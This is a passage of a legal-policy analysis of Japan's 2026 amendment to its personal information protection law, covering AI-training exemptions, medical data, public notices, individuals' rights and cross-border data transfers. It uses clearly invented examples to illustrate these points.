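The supermarket would also have to apply the necessity test to the training set, removing customers' names and phone numbers where it could. A vendor with 5,000 business clients would need an agreement and a matching notice from every client whose data it wanted to use. Large vendors will probably write standard texts for their clients to adopt, but each client would still have to decide whether the vendor needs the data.

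## Medical records and the dispute over sensitive data

Watanabe recounts that medical histories were central to the debate in both houses. On 12 May 2026, the government told the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance, which had raised the question, that the sharing exemption can cover unpublished medical histories with names attached.

The minister in charge, a former emergency doctor, gave the example of a developer who might want images that follow the course of pancreatic cancer but would not need the patients' names. The minister said the government would ask hospitals to remove such details before sharing data.

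To learn how tumours grow, the developer must know which scans belong to the same patient and in what order the hospital took them. A code can show this just as well as a name can. The name is usually in its own field of the image file, so the hospital can easily delete it. Doctors' notes are harder to anonymise because they may mention a patient's village, job or daughter. The draft necessity test would probably still let a hospital share notes that contain some names if the recipient needs the notes, so the minister's example is compatible with the answer of 12 May.

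### The case for pooling health data

A single hospital sees too few patients to answer many medical questions. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a hospital with 50,000 patients will often have no cases, while Japan will have about 1,200. Training a model to recognise the disease therefore requires scans from many hospitals.

A Cabinet Office panel has been working since September 2025 on a system for linking health databases. In its interim summary, reproduced in its reference materials of August 2026, the panel argues that universal health insurance has given Japan unusually good and uniform medical data. It wants researchers to follow patients across databases through a common identifier. It expects this to benefit treatments, drugs, devices and prevention, as well as the finances of a health system that is short of staff in an ageing country.

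Supporters of the exemption add that consent is a poor way to control such work. The legal scholar Katsuya Uga told Business Lawyers that the consent rule for sharing had been a shackle on companies developing AI, because they can't realistically ask everyone. The Cabinet Office (2026) describes the alternative as a move from "entry regulation", where a patient's consent decides whether data may enter a project, to "exit regulation", where data may enter without consent and the law controls what users do with it.

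In December 2025, before the APPI amendment, the Diet passed a health-care law that will let researchers and companies use pseudonymised records from public databases without necessarily obtaining the patients' consent. Ochiai (2026), in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, counts nine such databases, including one of health insurance claims and one of cancer cases. The government plans to add another based on electronic medical records.

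These databases weaken the argument that medical research needs the new exemption, because much of the research that supporters describe could use the pseudonymised records they provide. But the databases don't hold everything. An insurance claim, for instance, shows that a hospital billed for a scan but doesn't include the image. The exemption also covers images, notes and device readings that hospitals and companies keep themselves.

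### The Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act

Japan has had a special law for pooling medical records, the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, since 2017. It lets a hospital pass named records to a government-certified operator unless the patient objects. The operator can link one patient's records from several hospitals. It then anonymises or pseudonymises the records and supplies them to researchers and companies.

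The table draws mainly on a comparison of this law and the exemption in a June briefing by the office of opposition politician Ryo Koriyama. The last row follows from the two laws' definitions.

| | Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act | Sharing exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may receive named records | Operators certified after review by four ministers | Any business or public body that meets the conditions |
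| Can a patient refuse? | Yes | The exemption has no procedure for it |
| Secrecy of the recipient's staff | A duty backed by criminal penalties | No equivalent duty that Koriyama's office could find |
| What the recipient may pass on | Anonymised or pseudonymised records of individual patients | Only statistics or models that are not about individuals |

In the lower house, the Centrist Reform Alliance called this a "reversal". A special law normally adds protection for a sensitive field, but here a company without certification could obtain medical histories under the general law and train AI on them.

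According to Watanabe, the government replied that the two laws have different aims. The APPI covers every industry, and the exemption applies only to creating statistics. The government also said that certification would be a form of entry regulation and defeat the purpose of encouraging data use.

The first reply is partly convincing. Certified operators supply records of individual patients, which a drug company can study in many ways. A recipient under the exemption can release only general results, so fewer outsiders see a patient's record. But the critics were worried about an earlier step, when the recipient obtains named records. An ordinary analytics firm could hold the same charts as a certified operator, and its plan to publish only averages would not protect patients if an employee copied the charts or a hacker broke in.

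The second reply explains why the government didn't want to certify every company that studies shopping habits, but not why hospital records couldn't have a stricter rule. Koriyama's office proposed one for medical and other sensitive information, with prior certification, audits and penalties for breaches of secrecy. Such a rule would have slowed some projects, and a start-up with a single model to train might never have applied for certification. The government accepted more risk during the transfer to make entry easier, and relied on supervision afterwards.

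### Why medical organisations objected

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want to use more health data. On 18 June 2026 the Japan Association for Medical Informatics and the Japanese Medical Science Federation, an umbrella body for medical societies, sent the head of the Commission a joint *Opinion Expressing Concern about the "Statistics and AI Exception"* (2026), objecting to Article 30-2(5), the sharing exemption. The Federation told its member societies that it recognised the bill's aim of promoting data use but saw serious problems for the protection of personal information.

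Tomohiro Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital, went further at the upper house hearing the next day. According to Shimbun Akahata, Kuroda saw no advantage in the exemption and feared it would make the public, medical institutions and foreign research partners distrustful. Kuroda said the hospital would be too frightened to provide patient data under it. Akahata is partisan, but its short report also cites a supporter, Kyoto University professor Tatsuhiko Inatani, who agreed that data can't flow without a basis of trust.

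Akahata also reports Kuroda as saying that the exemption carries no duty to secure data against leaks, but the act does apply the APPI's security duties to recipients. The criticism makes more sense if it is about the lack of checks, since nobody has to inspect a recipient's security before it receives the records.

The Japan Medical Association had made a similar argument before the bill existed. Kimiyuki Nagashima, a member of its executive board, told the Cabinet Office panel in *The Japan Medical Association's View on the Use of Medical Information* (2025) that sharing without consent for statistics would greatly slow the secondary use of medical data. Nagashima cited the use of national identity cards as health insurance cards in Japan. Some insurance records had been linked to the wrong person, and the resulting distrust became the biggest obstacle to the cards' adoption.

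In December 2025 Nagashima proposed that the government expand and connect the existing public databases and those under the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, and reduce the paperwork of the opt-out procedure. Nagashima argued that this careful, gradual course would bring the data into use sooner, because distrust caused by haste would delay everything. Nagashima is also a director of the medical association's own data body, one of the operators certified under that law, and so isn't a neutral judge of it. Still, the proposal shows that the association accepted large-scale use of patient data without individual consent, though it wanted a known set of operators and a chance for patients to refuse.

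Other critics wanted to keep the consent requirement itself. The Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions, a group of hospitals and clinics, called for a prompt review of the law in a statement of 13 July 2026, three days after the Diet passed it. It warned that patients who don't trust a hospital with their information may avoid treatment or refuse to take part in research. It also pointed out that genetic information can affect a patient's relatives. A genome can reveal something about a brother or daughter even if the file doesn't name the patient.

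These predictions about trust are hard to test before the exemption takes effect. In the insurance-card episode, patients could see for themselves that records had been wrongly linked. Most patients will never learn that a hospital lawfully shared their scans, so their reaction may depend on the first scandal. Hospitals' reluctance is easier to predict. The exemption allows them to share data but doesn't require it, so if other large hospitals have the same fears as Kuroda, developers will get little of the data that supporters hope for.

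### The doctor's duty of confidentiality

Hospitals have another reason to hesitate. Article 134 of the Penal Code makes it a crime for doctors, pharmacists and members of certain other professions to disclose a secret they learned through their work, unless they have a justifiable reason. The maximum penalty is six months' imprisonment or a fine of 100,000 yen. Koriyama's office argued that the exemption would hollow out this duty "through the back door", because patients tell doctors about mental illness or hereditary disease believing that the doctors will not pass it on.

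A parliamentary vice-minister, answering for the health ministry in the lower house, said that sharing records under the exemption does not automatically make a breach of confidentiality lawful. That depends on all the circumstances, including whether the disclosure was appropriate. Following the exemption's conditions is one factor in the doctor's favour. These conditions include public notice, a written agreement, security measures, and bans on other uses and onward sharing (Watanabe).

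A transfer can be legal under the APPI and still be a crime under the Penal Code. Doctors have a justifiable reason to disclose an infectious disease when the law requires them to report it, but the exemption only permits disclosure.

Suppose a hospital sends pancreatic scans to a university company that is developing a diagnostic model. The hospital replaces names with codes, limits access and has good medical reasons for the project. A court would probably find that disclosure appropriate. If the hospital instead sent complete charts, with names, to a firm that wants to forecast demand for nursing homes, the case for disclosure would be much weaker, even if both sides had published their notices and the firm could argue that it needed the charts. Many projects will fall between these two examples, and the ministry's answer gives doctors no way to be sure in advance whether a disclosure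 is appropriate.

The duty also depends on the holder's profession, not on the kind of data. It covers Hanako Sato's doctor and pharmacist, but generally not a company whose fitness app records her tremor or a supermarket that can guess her illness from her purchases. City officials who handle health-check results have a separate duty of secrecy as public servants. A company seeking health data may therefore find it easiest to get it from businesses outside medicine, where patients have the least reason to expect confidentiality.

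### Research ethics and other routes for hospitals

Hospitals that do research must also follow the government's ethical guidelines for life science and medical research involving human subjects. These generally require an ethics committee to review the research plan. When a study reuses existing records, the guidelines often allow the hospital to announce the study and let patients opt out, instead of getting each patient's consent.

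The exemption doesn't require an ethics review or a chance for patients to refuse. The research ethics guidelines are not a statute, but they still apply under the amendment, so a hospital that shares records for a medical study would probably still need its ethics committee to review the plan. It is less clear whether a review is needed when a company uses the records to develop a product, because the hospital might think it is only supplying data while the committee considers the whole project research on the hospital's patients.

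A hospital conducting a genuine study may not need the exemption. The amendment confirms that hospitals can count as academic research institutions, which brings them within the APPI's research exceptions. The exceptions for protecting life and for public health currently apply only when consent is difficult to obtain, and the amendment extends them to cases where there is a "reasonable ground" for not obtaining it. Ochiai expects the public-health change to matter for pandemics and for large studies in which asking every patient has proved unworkable. The exemption's main use in medicine may therefore be commercial AI development that doesn't fit these exceptions.

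### The defeated amendment and point 4

Three opposition groups, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze, proposed the upper house amendment that would have excluded sensitive personal information from the exemptions. Only a minority of the committee voted for it on 8 July 2026 (Watanabe).

The amendment would have barred hospitals from using the sharing exemption to provide medical histories, with or without patients' names. That would have ruled out both the pancreatic scans the minister cited and the raw charts that worried critics. If the change applied to both exemptions, it would also have made the collection exemption useless, because that exemption covers only sensitive information. Developers who collect data from the web would then have faced the same uncertainty as under the Commission's 2023 warning to OpenAI.

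Lower house members had proposed narrower measures during debate. The Centrist Reform Alliance demanded that hospitals remove names before sharing records, which would have allowed them to share the scans but not most of the named charts. A member of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party suggested guidelines for medicine and other fields, so at least one supporter of the bill also thought the general rules needed some additions.

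The upper house committee took up part of this in point 4 of its resolution. The lower house had asked only for thorough security and supervision of contractors where organisations handle sensitive information to create statistics. The upper house committee made such handling a priority for supervision and called for revised medical guidelines that explain how the exemption relates to doctors' confidentiality and to the research ethics guidelines. Its request that the government respect other laws also matters in medicine. The cancer database, for example, has its own statute, so a company that wants those records presumably can't use the exemption to get around that statute.

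Watanabe sees the resolution as moving a safeguard that the Diet left out of the act into rules and guidelines. The safeguard is much weaker there. The committee asked the government to explain how the exemption relates to confidentiality, which it could do without forbidding any transfer. Officials can use guidelines to tell doctors which disclosures they consider appropriate, but the guidelines can't bind a court applying the Penal Code. They could still change what hospitals do. If they list pseudonymised scans as acceptable and raw charts as unacceptable, few hospital lawyers would approve sharing the charts.

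The government had not settled these questions by the autumn, and the Commission's October draft left the guidelines for later. The Commission and the health ministry probably need to revise their joint guidance for medical and care providers.

A new medical law may supersede that guidance. The Cabinet Office is still considering whether to have a special law. If its panel's plans require legislation, the government aims to submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session, probably before the exemptions take effect. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations argued in *Opinion on How Medical and Related Information Should Be Used* (2026) that two other laws must come first, one on patients' rights and one on privacy in medicine that recognises the protection of personal information as a fundamental right. If the Diet passes a special law, it could require certified operators or a right to refuse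 for all pooled medical records. It could also add another route and leave the exemption available, as happened with the 2017 law.

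## What must be published, and what individuals can still do

Neither exemption requires an organisation to tell people individually that it is using their data. The organisation must publish a notice, but people have to find it themselves. None of the conditions listed in One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Amendments to the APPI* (2026) involves contacting the people whose data is used.

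The APPI does normally require a business to contact people directly after a serious leak of their data. If hackers break into a company that received data under the sharing exemption, some people may learn only from the breach letter that the company had their records. If the provider removed names and addresses before the transfer, the company may not be able to write to them.

The amendment is also stricter about facial-recognition data. A business must tell people who is handling the data, for what purpose and how to make requests, or make that information easy to find. Watanabe says that a sign reading only "facial recognition in use" will not be enough. Shoppers walking past a camera may at least see a sign, but they have no similar chance to notice when a shop sends their purchase histories to another company.

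### What a notice must contain

The act fixes two items, the names and the planned work, and leaves the rest to the Commission.

| | Collection exemption | Sharing exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who publishes | The collector | The provider and the recipient |
| Names | The collector's | Both parties' |
| Planned work | The statistics creation or AI development, or the planned sharing | The recipient's statistics creation or AI development |
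| Other items | Left to the Commission's rules | Left to the Commission's rules |
| When | Before collecting | Before the transfer |
| Who must keep the notice up | The collector | The recipient |

Watanabe expects that organisations will have to specify where the data comes from, what kinds of information it includes, whether they will share it and whom to contact. Without contact details, a reader who objects would not know where to send a request.

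As the last row of the table shows, the act makes the recipient keep its notice public for as long as it handles the data, but Watanabe describes no such duty for the provider. A supermarket could apparently take down its notice once it had handed over the data. Customers who checked its website a year later would then find no notice, and they might not know the recipient's name.

There also seems to be no minimum interval between publishing a notice and using the data, so a developer could apparently start collecting data the same day it publishes the notice.

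### Keeping the notice accurate

An organisation must normally publish any substantive change before making it. It may announce formal changes, such as a new company name, promptly afterwards. According to the October draft, the Commission's rules will specify which changes can be announced afterwards.

This is awkward for AI projects because, as Watanabe points out, the training data, purposes and uses of generative AI change during development. Engineers often find out which data they need by training a model and seeing where it fails.

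Suppose a company announces in June that it will train a speech-recognition model on recordings from 30 call centres. By September it has found that the model misunderstands older people, and it wants recordings from a hospital's helpline. The hospital is a new provider, so both sides need notices and an agreement before the transfer. In November the sales team proposes a second model that measures how often callers become angry, to show which products cause the most trouble. Because this is a new aim, the company must change its notice in advance, and so must each call centre whose recordings it wants to use. It has to leave out recordings from any call centre that refuses. Until the notices change, it also has to stop its engineers from trying out the idea on data they already have.

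Companies would avoid much of this work by publishing a vague notice. "Development of AI technology" would cover both models and almost anything else, but readers would learn little from it. If the Commission requires the specific descriptions that Watanabe expects, companies won't be able to use such vague wording. The Commission could still let them leave out details that change often and matter little to the people in the data, such as the model's size or version number.

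### Where people would find it

In its October draft, the secretariat calls for a publication method that is highly transparent and easy to search. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent*, reports that organisations would have to use a public web page that search engines can read. Each sharing arrangement would have one page naming both parties. These proposals could still change.

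This would be stricter than the ordinary meaning of "publish" under the APPI. Under the Commission's existing guidelines, a poster in a shop or a leaflet on its counter counts as publishing, as does a web page. A poster reaches only people who visit the shop. A journalist or consumer group could compare the web pages of a thousand companies, but could not easily collect their posters. A single page for each arrangement would also help a customer who returns a year later, if the page had to stay up for as long as the recipient's notice.

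The collection exemption needs a central list more than the sharing exemption does. A supermarket's customer could search for the supermarket's name together with "statistics creation", but someone whose illness a neighbour mentioned in a blog post has no company name to search for, because any developer in the world might have copied the post.

The Diet's lower house committee asked the Commission to keep track of the situation and publish necessary information itself, in addition to what organisations publish, so that people can easily learn about these uses. The upper house committee went further, asking the Commission to monitor the notices, including those of foreign companies, and to demand reports from organisations where appropriate. Watanabe concludes that a notice on a company's own website will not be enough, and that the Commission is expected to compile a list.

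That may be reading too much into the resolutions, since neither committee expressly asked for a register. Businesses that use the older opt-out route must file their notices with the Commission, which publishes them. The October draft sets out no such filing step for the exemptions, so the Commission would have to search for notices like everyone else and could easily miss a company that published nothing. But the government told the Diet that it would use the number of notices as one measure of how the system is working (Watanabe reports the answer). It will need some way to count them, and a filing duty would be the simplest.

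People would still have to check even a complete list. Uga says the Commission has about 240 staff and doubts that they can catch every violation.

### An example: call recordings for a speech model

Suppose Hanako Sato once phoned a supermarket, the invented Aozora Stores, to change a delivery. She explained that Parkinson's disease had made it hard for her to carry her shopping. In 2028 the supermarket publishes this notice:

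> Aozora Stores will provide recordings of customer-service calls to Koto Speech under Article 30-2(5) of the APPI. Koto Speech will use them to train a general model that turns spoken Japanese into text. The data consists of about 40,000 hours of calls received from April 2025 to March 2028, with transcripts. Aozora Stores will remove names, addresses and phone numbers from the transcripts but will not alter the recordings. Koto Speech will not provide the recordings to any third party. A contractor will store them on its behalf. This notice was published on 1 June 2028, and the transfer will begin on 15 June 2028. The contact for this notice is the privacy office at Aozora Stores.

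Only the two names and the description of the model come from the items fixed in the act. The rest are details that Watanabe expects or that a careful company might add, and the Commission may not require all of them.

If Sato finds the page, she learns that another company will receive the original audio of calls from a period when she phoned, including any names callers spoke. She also learns whom to contact, and she has two weeks before the transfer.

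She can't tell whether the data includes her call, or whether anyone has checked the recordings for remarks about illness. She doesn't know how long Koto Speech will keep them, who will be able to listen to them, whether the company will test the finished model for memorised speech, or who will buy the model. Her daughter, who made some of the calls for her, may not think of herself as a customer.

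Sato could ask the supermarket what data it holds about her, since the APPI already gives people a right to disclosure. According to the health ministry's slides on the 2020 and 2021 amendments, the 2020 amendment also let people see a business's records of giving their personal data to third parties or receiving it from them. Watanabe lists Article 29, which requires such records, among the rules that the 2026 amendment adapts for the exemptions. If the records identify individual customers, Sato could find out whether her call was among those shared, but she would have to know to ask.

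### Requests under Article 35

Article 35 lets a person ask a business to stop using their data, erase it or stop sharing it. The October draft shows that people can still make these requests under the exemptions. Sato would ask Aozora Stores to stop sharing her call, and Koto Speech to stop using it or erase it.

But a person needs a legal ground for the request. At first the grounds were limited to certain violations of the law. The 2020 amendment added cases where the handling may harm the person's rights or legitimate interests. The 2026 amendment also lets two groups of people make the request without showing any violation.

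| Ground | How it might apply |
| --- | --- |
| Unlawful acquisition or use | Aozora's recipient uses the calls to choose whom to send advertising |
| Unlawful sharing | Aozora shares the calls without publishing a notice |
| The business no longer needs the data | Koto Speech has finished the project but keeps the recordings |
| A serious leak | Hackers copy the recordings |
| Possible harm to rights or legitimate interests | A recording would help a violent former partner find the caller |
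| Facial-recognition data | No violation needed, with some exceptions |
| Data about a child under 16 | No violation needed, with some exceptions |

Most adults therefore can't refuse in advance. If Aozora and Koto Speech follow the rules, Sato's objection to AI training isn't enough by itself. She could argue that sharing a remark about her illness may harm her interests. The companies would answer that statistics creation, by definition, poses little risk to people's rights. To succeed, she would probably need to point to something particular about her situation or to poor security at Koto Speech. Under the older opt-out route, any objection is enough.

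Parents have a stronger position because, from the day the amendment takes full effect, they can generally ask a business to stop using or sharing the data of a child under 16, even if the business has done nothing wrong. They could use this to refuse in advance if they learned of a project in time, or if they sent the request to every company that holds their child's data. There are exceptions, such as when stopping would seriously disrupt the business. In its February 2025 paper, the Commission also suggested an exception for data acquired with the consent of the child's legal representative, usually a parent. A broad exception for consent would remove much of the right, because parents often agree to a service's terms when they open an account.

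People can also limit what developers may collect from the web. Sato can delete her own posts or restrict who can see them before a crawler collects them, but she can't do that with her neighbour's blog.

If a request is justified, the business must act without delay, as far as necessary to correct the violation or prevent the harm. If stopping would be very expensive or otherwise difficult, it can take other protective measures instead. It must tell the person what it has decided. The person can sue at once if the business refuses, or two weeks after the request arrived if it doesn't reply. Uga recalls that businesses feared a flood of lawsuits when the Diet made these requests enforceable in court in 2015, but it never came. This suggests that individual lawsuits put little pressure on companies.

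### Data that a company can't match to a person

Article 35 covers only personal data that a business has the authority to correct, erase or stop using. Much of the material in an AI project may fall outside it. A contractor usually lacks that authority, so the request has to go to its client. A folder of copied web pages may not count as a searchable database of personal information, even if thousands of the pages contain names. Under the exemptions, the amendment extends several security duties to material outside such databases, but Watanabe does not list Article 35 among them. The October draft includes Article 35 requests in its diagram of web scraping, so the secretariat evidently expects them to apply in at least some cases.

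The rights in Articles 33 to 40 are even harder to exercise over browsing histories. Watanabe explains that they do not directly cover information that can be used to reach a person without identifying them, such as an online identifier. An advertising network that holds a history tied to such an identifier could therefore refuse Sato's request. She might have to wait until a recipient linked the history to her account, and then send that recipient her request.

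Removing names before a transfer also makes it harder to delete a person's data on request. If Koto Speech receives only coded recordings, it can't find Sato's call when she writes to it. Aozora Stores may still have the list that connects codes to customers and could tell Koto Speech which recording to delete. Members of the Diet raised a similar problem with facial-recognition data, since a business has to compare a person's face with its database before it can erase the matching entry. According to Watanabe, the government replied that a business may handle the data temporarily for that purpose. The same reasoning ought to allow a company to use a code to delete a call, but the Commission has not said so.

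### What a request can change after training

Suppose Sato's request succeeds in September, after Koto Speech has trained its model. The company deletes her recording and can't use it for the next version, but the existing model stays as it is. If the model meets the definition in Article 2(13), it contains no information about any individual, so Article 35 doesn't cover it.

Her five-minute call was one part in 480,000 of the 40,000 hours. Retraining without it would probably cost a lot and produce a model that works the same way. This supports both the company's refusal to retrain and the Commission's view that such projects affect each person very little.

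If the model has memorised Sato's call and sometimes outputs her name and illness, however, she could argue that the model itself now contains her personal data. Koto Speech might still rely on the exception for expensive measures and offer a filter that blocks her name. Methods for removing data from a trained model are unreliable, and nobody could recall copies that customers had already downloaded. A request is therefore most effective after the notice is published and before training starts, when people are least likely to have heard of the project.

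### Complaints under Article 40

Article 40 requires businesses to try to handle complaints properly and promptly. The October draft applies this duty to the provider and the recipient under both exemptions. Sato doesn't need a legal ground to complain, so a complaint is the only option for someone who simply dislikes the project.

The business may listen to a complaint and continue anyway. But if 200 customers complain about the same notice, Aozora Stores may decide that the project isn't worth the trouble. It can also choose to let people refuse. Anyone who suspects a violation can report it to the Commission.

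### Publication compared with consent

The Commission justified dropping consent by saying that the finished statistics are unlikely to harm anyone's rights. In its February 2025 paper, it wanted publication, the written agreement, and the bans on other uses and onward sharing mainly to guarantee that organisations would use the data only for statistics. It did not present publication as a chance for people to refuse the use of their data.

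For that purpose, a notice can work even if few people read it. One journalist who sees that a company is describing a hiring tool as statistics creation can alert everyone else, whereas consent depends on each person understanding the request. But a notice only describes what a company plans to do. A company that secretly uses call recordings for advertising can publish the same notice as Koto Speech, and outsiders won't see the difference.

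Critics such as Koriyama's office were more concerned about the individual's loss of control. People can hardly act on notices they never see, and there is good evidence that few would read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed terms requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Those students had a link to the documents in front of them, so a notice on the website of an unfamiliar speech company would attract far fewer readers.

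The experiment counts just as much against consent, because nearly all the students agreed to terms they had not understood. If most people consent this way, the exemptions take away less control than they first appear to.

The two systems still differ in what happens when a person does nothing. When the law requires consent, data isn't shared until the person agrees, whereas under the exemptions it can be shared unless the person has a legal ground to stop it. A consent requirement lets the few people who care a great deal about their privacy protect themselves by saying no. Under the exemptions, even someone who reads every notice usually can't refuse, so making notices easier to find would not fully answer the critics.

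As Uga says, asking everyone is unrealistic for developers who scrape the web. But a supermarket that already emails its loyalty-card members every week could add a paragraph about the project and a link for opting out. Refusals might make the data less representative, and handling them would cost money. Japan's 2017 medical data law already lets patients object despite these drawbacks. The Commission probably can't turn a duty to publish into a duty to write to every customer, but companies can choose to write to them.

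## Foreign developers, transfers abroad and foreign law

According to Watanabe, the government told the Diet that foreign companies can use the exemptions if they have a system for complying with Japanese law. The rules that then apply to them depend on how they get the data.

The APPI applies to a company abroad that handles information about people in Japan to supply them with goods or services. The Commission could therefore address its 2023 warning to two American OpenAI companies. A Californian developer with Japanese customers needs the collection exemption to copy sensitive information from the web, and must publish the same notice as a developer in Tokyo. If the Californian developer has no customers in Japan, the APPI may not apply, and the developer could copy the same pages without publishing a notice.

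No Japanese organisation provides any data in these cases. The rules on transfers abroad matter when a foreign company wants data that someone in Japan already holds.

### Sending data to a recipient abroad

Article 28 normally requires a person's specific consent before a business gives their data to a third party in another country. In a 2022 seminar, *Practical Handling of Data Transferred Abroad under the 2020 Amendment*, the lawyer Takayuki Matsuo distinguished transfers based on consent from those based on the recipient's own protective measures. The Commission's guidelines on transfers abroad separately cover the countries whose protection Japan recognises as equivalent to its own, which are the United Kingdom and the members of the European Economic Area.

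If Aozora Stores gives its call recordings to a speech company in California instead of Koto Speech, the sharing exemption's notice, written agreement and necessity requirements still apply. Article 30-2(5) also requires the Californian company to have a system that meets Japanese standards. Under the existing rules on transfers, a recipient can usually show this with a contract that commits it to equivalent protection, or with certification under an international scheme.

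Aozora must then make sure the protection continues, and information about it must be public. Paragraph 13 of Article 30-2 sets aside Article 28(3), under which a business gives people this information only when they ask (Watanabe explains the change). Publication suits the exemption better because Hanako Sato doesn't know about the transfer and so can't ask about it.

The October draft leaves the details of the required system to the Commission's rules. Under the existing rules, a business should check about once a year that the recipient still protects the data and that no foreign law interferes. If the recipient can no longer protect the data, the business must stop sending it. Stopping would achieve little once the Californian company had all 40,000 hours of calls, so Aozora would need a contractual right to have them deleted.

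The October draft also applies the rules on transfers abroad to recipients and collectors that send data to foreign contractors. An American company's Japanese subsidiary couldn't receive the recordings and pass them to its parent under the exemption, because the parent is a separate company. Aozora would have to name the parent as the recipient. The subsidiary could instead hire the parent as a contractor, but then the parent couldn't use the recordings for its own models.

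However, the Commission's existing guidelines treat a foreign company as a domestic recipient if it uses a database of personal information for its business inside Japan, for instance through a Tokyo office. Moving data from that office to the same company's servers overseas isn't a transfer to a third party, although the company must still keep the data secure. Unless the new rules change this, the largest foreign developers may face fewer checks than a small one with no Japanese office.

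### Whether the exemption relaxes the rules

The government said repeatedly that the exemption does not relax the rules on transfers abroad. This is accurate for the safeguards required of the recipient. Article 28 doesn't apply when one of the exceptions listed in Article 27(1) does, such as a threat to someone's life. If the Diet had added statistics creation to that list, a recipient abroad would not have needed a system of safeguards. The Diet instead wrote a separate article that makes such a system a condition of the exemption.

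But under the exemption, Aozora will no longer need Sato's consent, which Article 28 now requires. The standard of protection for data sent abroad stays the same, but more data will probably leave Japan.

It isn't clear whether a recipient in France or Britain also needs to prove that it has a suitable system. Watanabe describes the condition as applying to foreign recipients generally. But recipients in the recognised countries don't need such a system under Article 28, and it would be odd for the exemption to be stricter for them without explanation.

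### Foreign cloud servers

Many Japanese developers rent computing power from foreign cloud companies. Under the "cloud exception", an interpretation in the Commission's published Q&A, storing data with such a company is neither sharing nor entrustment if, under the contract and in practice, the company doesn't handle the personal data. In March 2024 the Commission warned that the ordinary rules apply to cloud companies that do handle the data (Watanabe describes both the exception and the warning).

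If Koto Speech rents bare servers in Virginia and runs the training itself, the exception may apply. If the cloud company's staff also transcribe or label the recordings, the cloud company is a contractor abroad and needs a system that meets Japanese standards. In both cases, Koto Speech has to keep the recordings secure, which includes finding out about the legal environment where they are stored.

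Diet members asked what developers must do if a foreign government could demand access to training data on such servers. The Japanese government answered that a developer must either inform people and get their consent, or manage the risk through contracts and supervision of contractors. Asking for consent would defeat the purpose of the exemption, so in practice developers will rely on contracts.

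A contract can't stop a foreign government from using its legal powers. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the servers are, so renting an American company's data centre in Osaka would not remove the risk. Encryption protects stored recordings if only Koto Speech has the key, but ordinary training requires readable data. Removing names before the upload and deleting the recordings soon afterwards are more dependable precautions, because they leave less data to demand. The contract can also require the cloud company to challenge excessive requests and, where the law allows, to report them.

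### Economic security and digital sovereignty

Some Diet members objected to foreign involvement more broadly. According to Watanabe, they included members of the Democratic Party for the People in the lower house and Sanseito in the upper house. They raised the possibility that companies linked to foreign intelligence services would obtain Japanese data, and that Japan would become a "digital colony". They also asked whether Japan needed a version of the American law that requires agents of foreign governments to register.

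Sanseito opposed both the APPI bill and the companion bill on government-held data on these grounds.

The government replied that the rules on transfers abroad still applied, and that security duties and cooperation with other ministries and foreign authorities would prevent an uncontrolled outflow of data. It said it would also refuse to supply government-held data if doing so would harm the public interest, though that assurance seems to concern the companion bill. It had no plans at that stage for a reciprocity rule, which would deny data to companies from countries that don't give Japanese companies similar access.

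These replies don't fully answer the concern about intelligence services. The required system covers how a recipient protects personal data, but not who owns the recipient or which government can put pressure on it. A company with hidden ties to an intelligence service could sign a contract with strong protections, and no authority reviews recipients in advance. The risk of access from abroad is real. In 2021 it emerged that engineers at a Chinese affiliate of LINE, Japan's most popular messaging service, had been able to see Japanese users' personal information.

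The "digital colony" complaint is partly economic. Japanese shops and hospitals might supply the data for foreign models and then pay to use those models. Data protection rules can't prevent that, and the government's answers on security didn't address it. Excluding foreign recipients would have kept some data in Japan, but it would also have stopped a Japanese hospital from choosing a foreign partner with better technology, and it wouldn't have stopped foreign developers from collecting data on the public web. Japan has also promised in trade agreements, including the Trans-Pacific Partnership, not to restrict business transfers of data without a legitimate policy reason.

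### Data that arrives from Europe

In January 2019 the European Commission found that Japan's protection of personal data is adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to the European Union's. European companies can therefore send personal data to Japanese businesses without special contracts. The finding depends partly on supplementary rules that Japan's Commission adopted to fill gaps between the two systems. These rules bind businesses that receive data under the finding.

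Under these rules, a Japanese business must treat facts such as sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive. It must record the purpose for which it received the data and use the data only for that purpose. It must also meet extra conditions before sending the data to a third country.

The supplementary rule that limits European data to its original purpose is hard to reconcile with the sharing exemption. Suppose a French hotel company sends guests' bookings to its Japanese affiliate so that the affiliate can arrange their stays, and the affiliate then wants to share them with a developer training a model of travel demand. The exemption lifts the APPI's own limit on purpose, Article 18. The better reading is probably that the affiliate still can't use the exemption for these guests unless the original purpose covered such sharing, because the supplementary rule exists to give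 Europeans more protection than the APPI does, and the European Commission relied on it. The opposing argument is that the rule only spells out Article 18 for European data, so the exemption lifts it too.

Japan and the European Commission have a precedent for a compromise. When Japan introduced pseudonymised information, they agreed that businesses could put European data in this category only for statistical purposes, and could not use the results to make decisions about particular people. The Commission thus accepted looser rules for statistics, but with a limit on later use that Article 2(13) lacks.

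Both Diet committees asked the government to consider consistency with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The upper house committee tied this request to the interpretation of statistics creation. The October draft reproduces both requests, but its diagrams of the exemptions do not treat European data separately. Until the Commission settles the point, a careful affiliate would leave European guests' data out of the shared dataset. It should be able to identify that data because it already has to record where the data came from.

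The European Commission completed its first review of the finding in April 2023 and is expected to review it again every four years. A review in 2027 would probably come before the exemptions take effect. The Commission can amend or suspend the finding, so Japan has a strong reason to settle the treatment of European data by the time of that review.

### How European law treats statistics and AI training

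The GDPR generally allows a company to reuse data it collected for another purpose to produce statistics if it follows Article 89, which requires safeguards such as collecting no more than necessary and using pseudonymised data where that is enough. Recital 162, part of the law's explanatory introduction, describes the result as aggregate data rather than personal data, and states that neither the result nor the underlying data should be used to support decisions about a particular person.

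That condition would help the borrower who was refused a loan because of a model trained on other people's records. Article 2(13) allows a lender to apply a general finding to her, but a European lender that built its model under the statistical provision would have trouble justifying using that model to refuse her.

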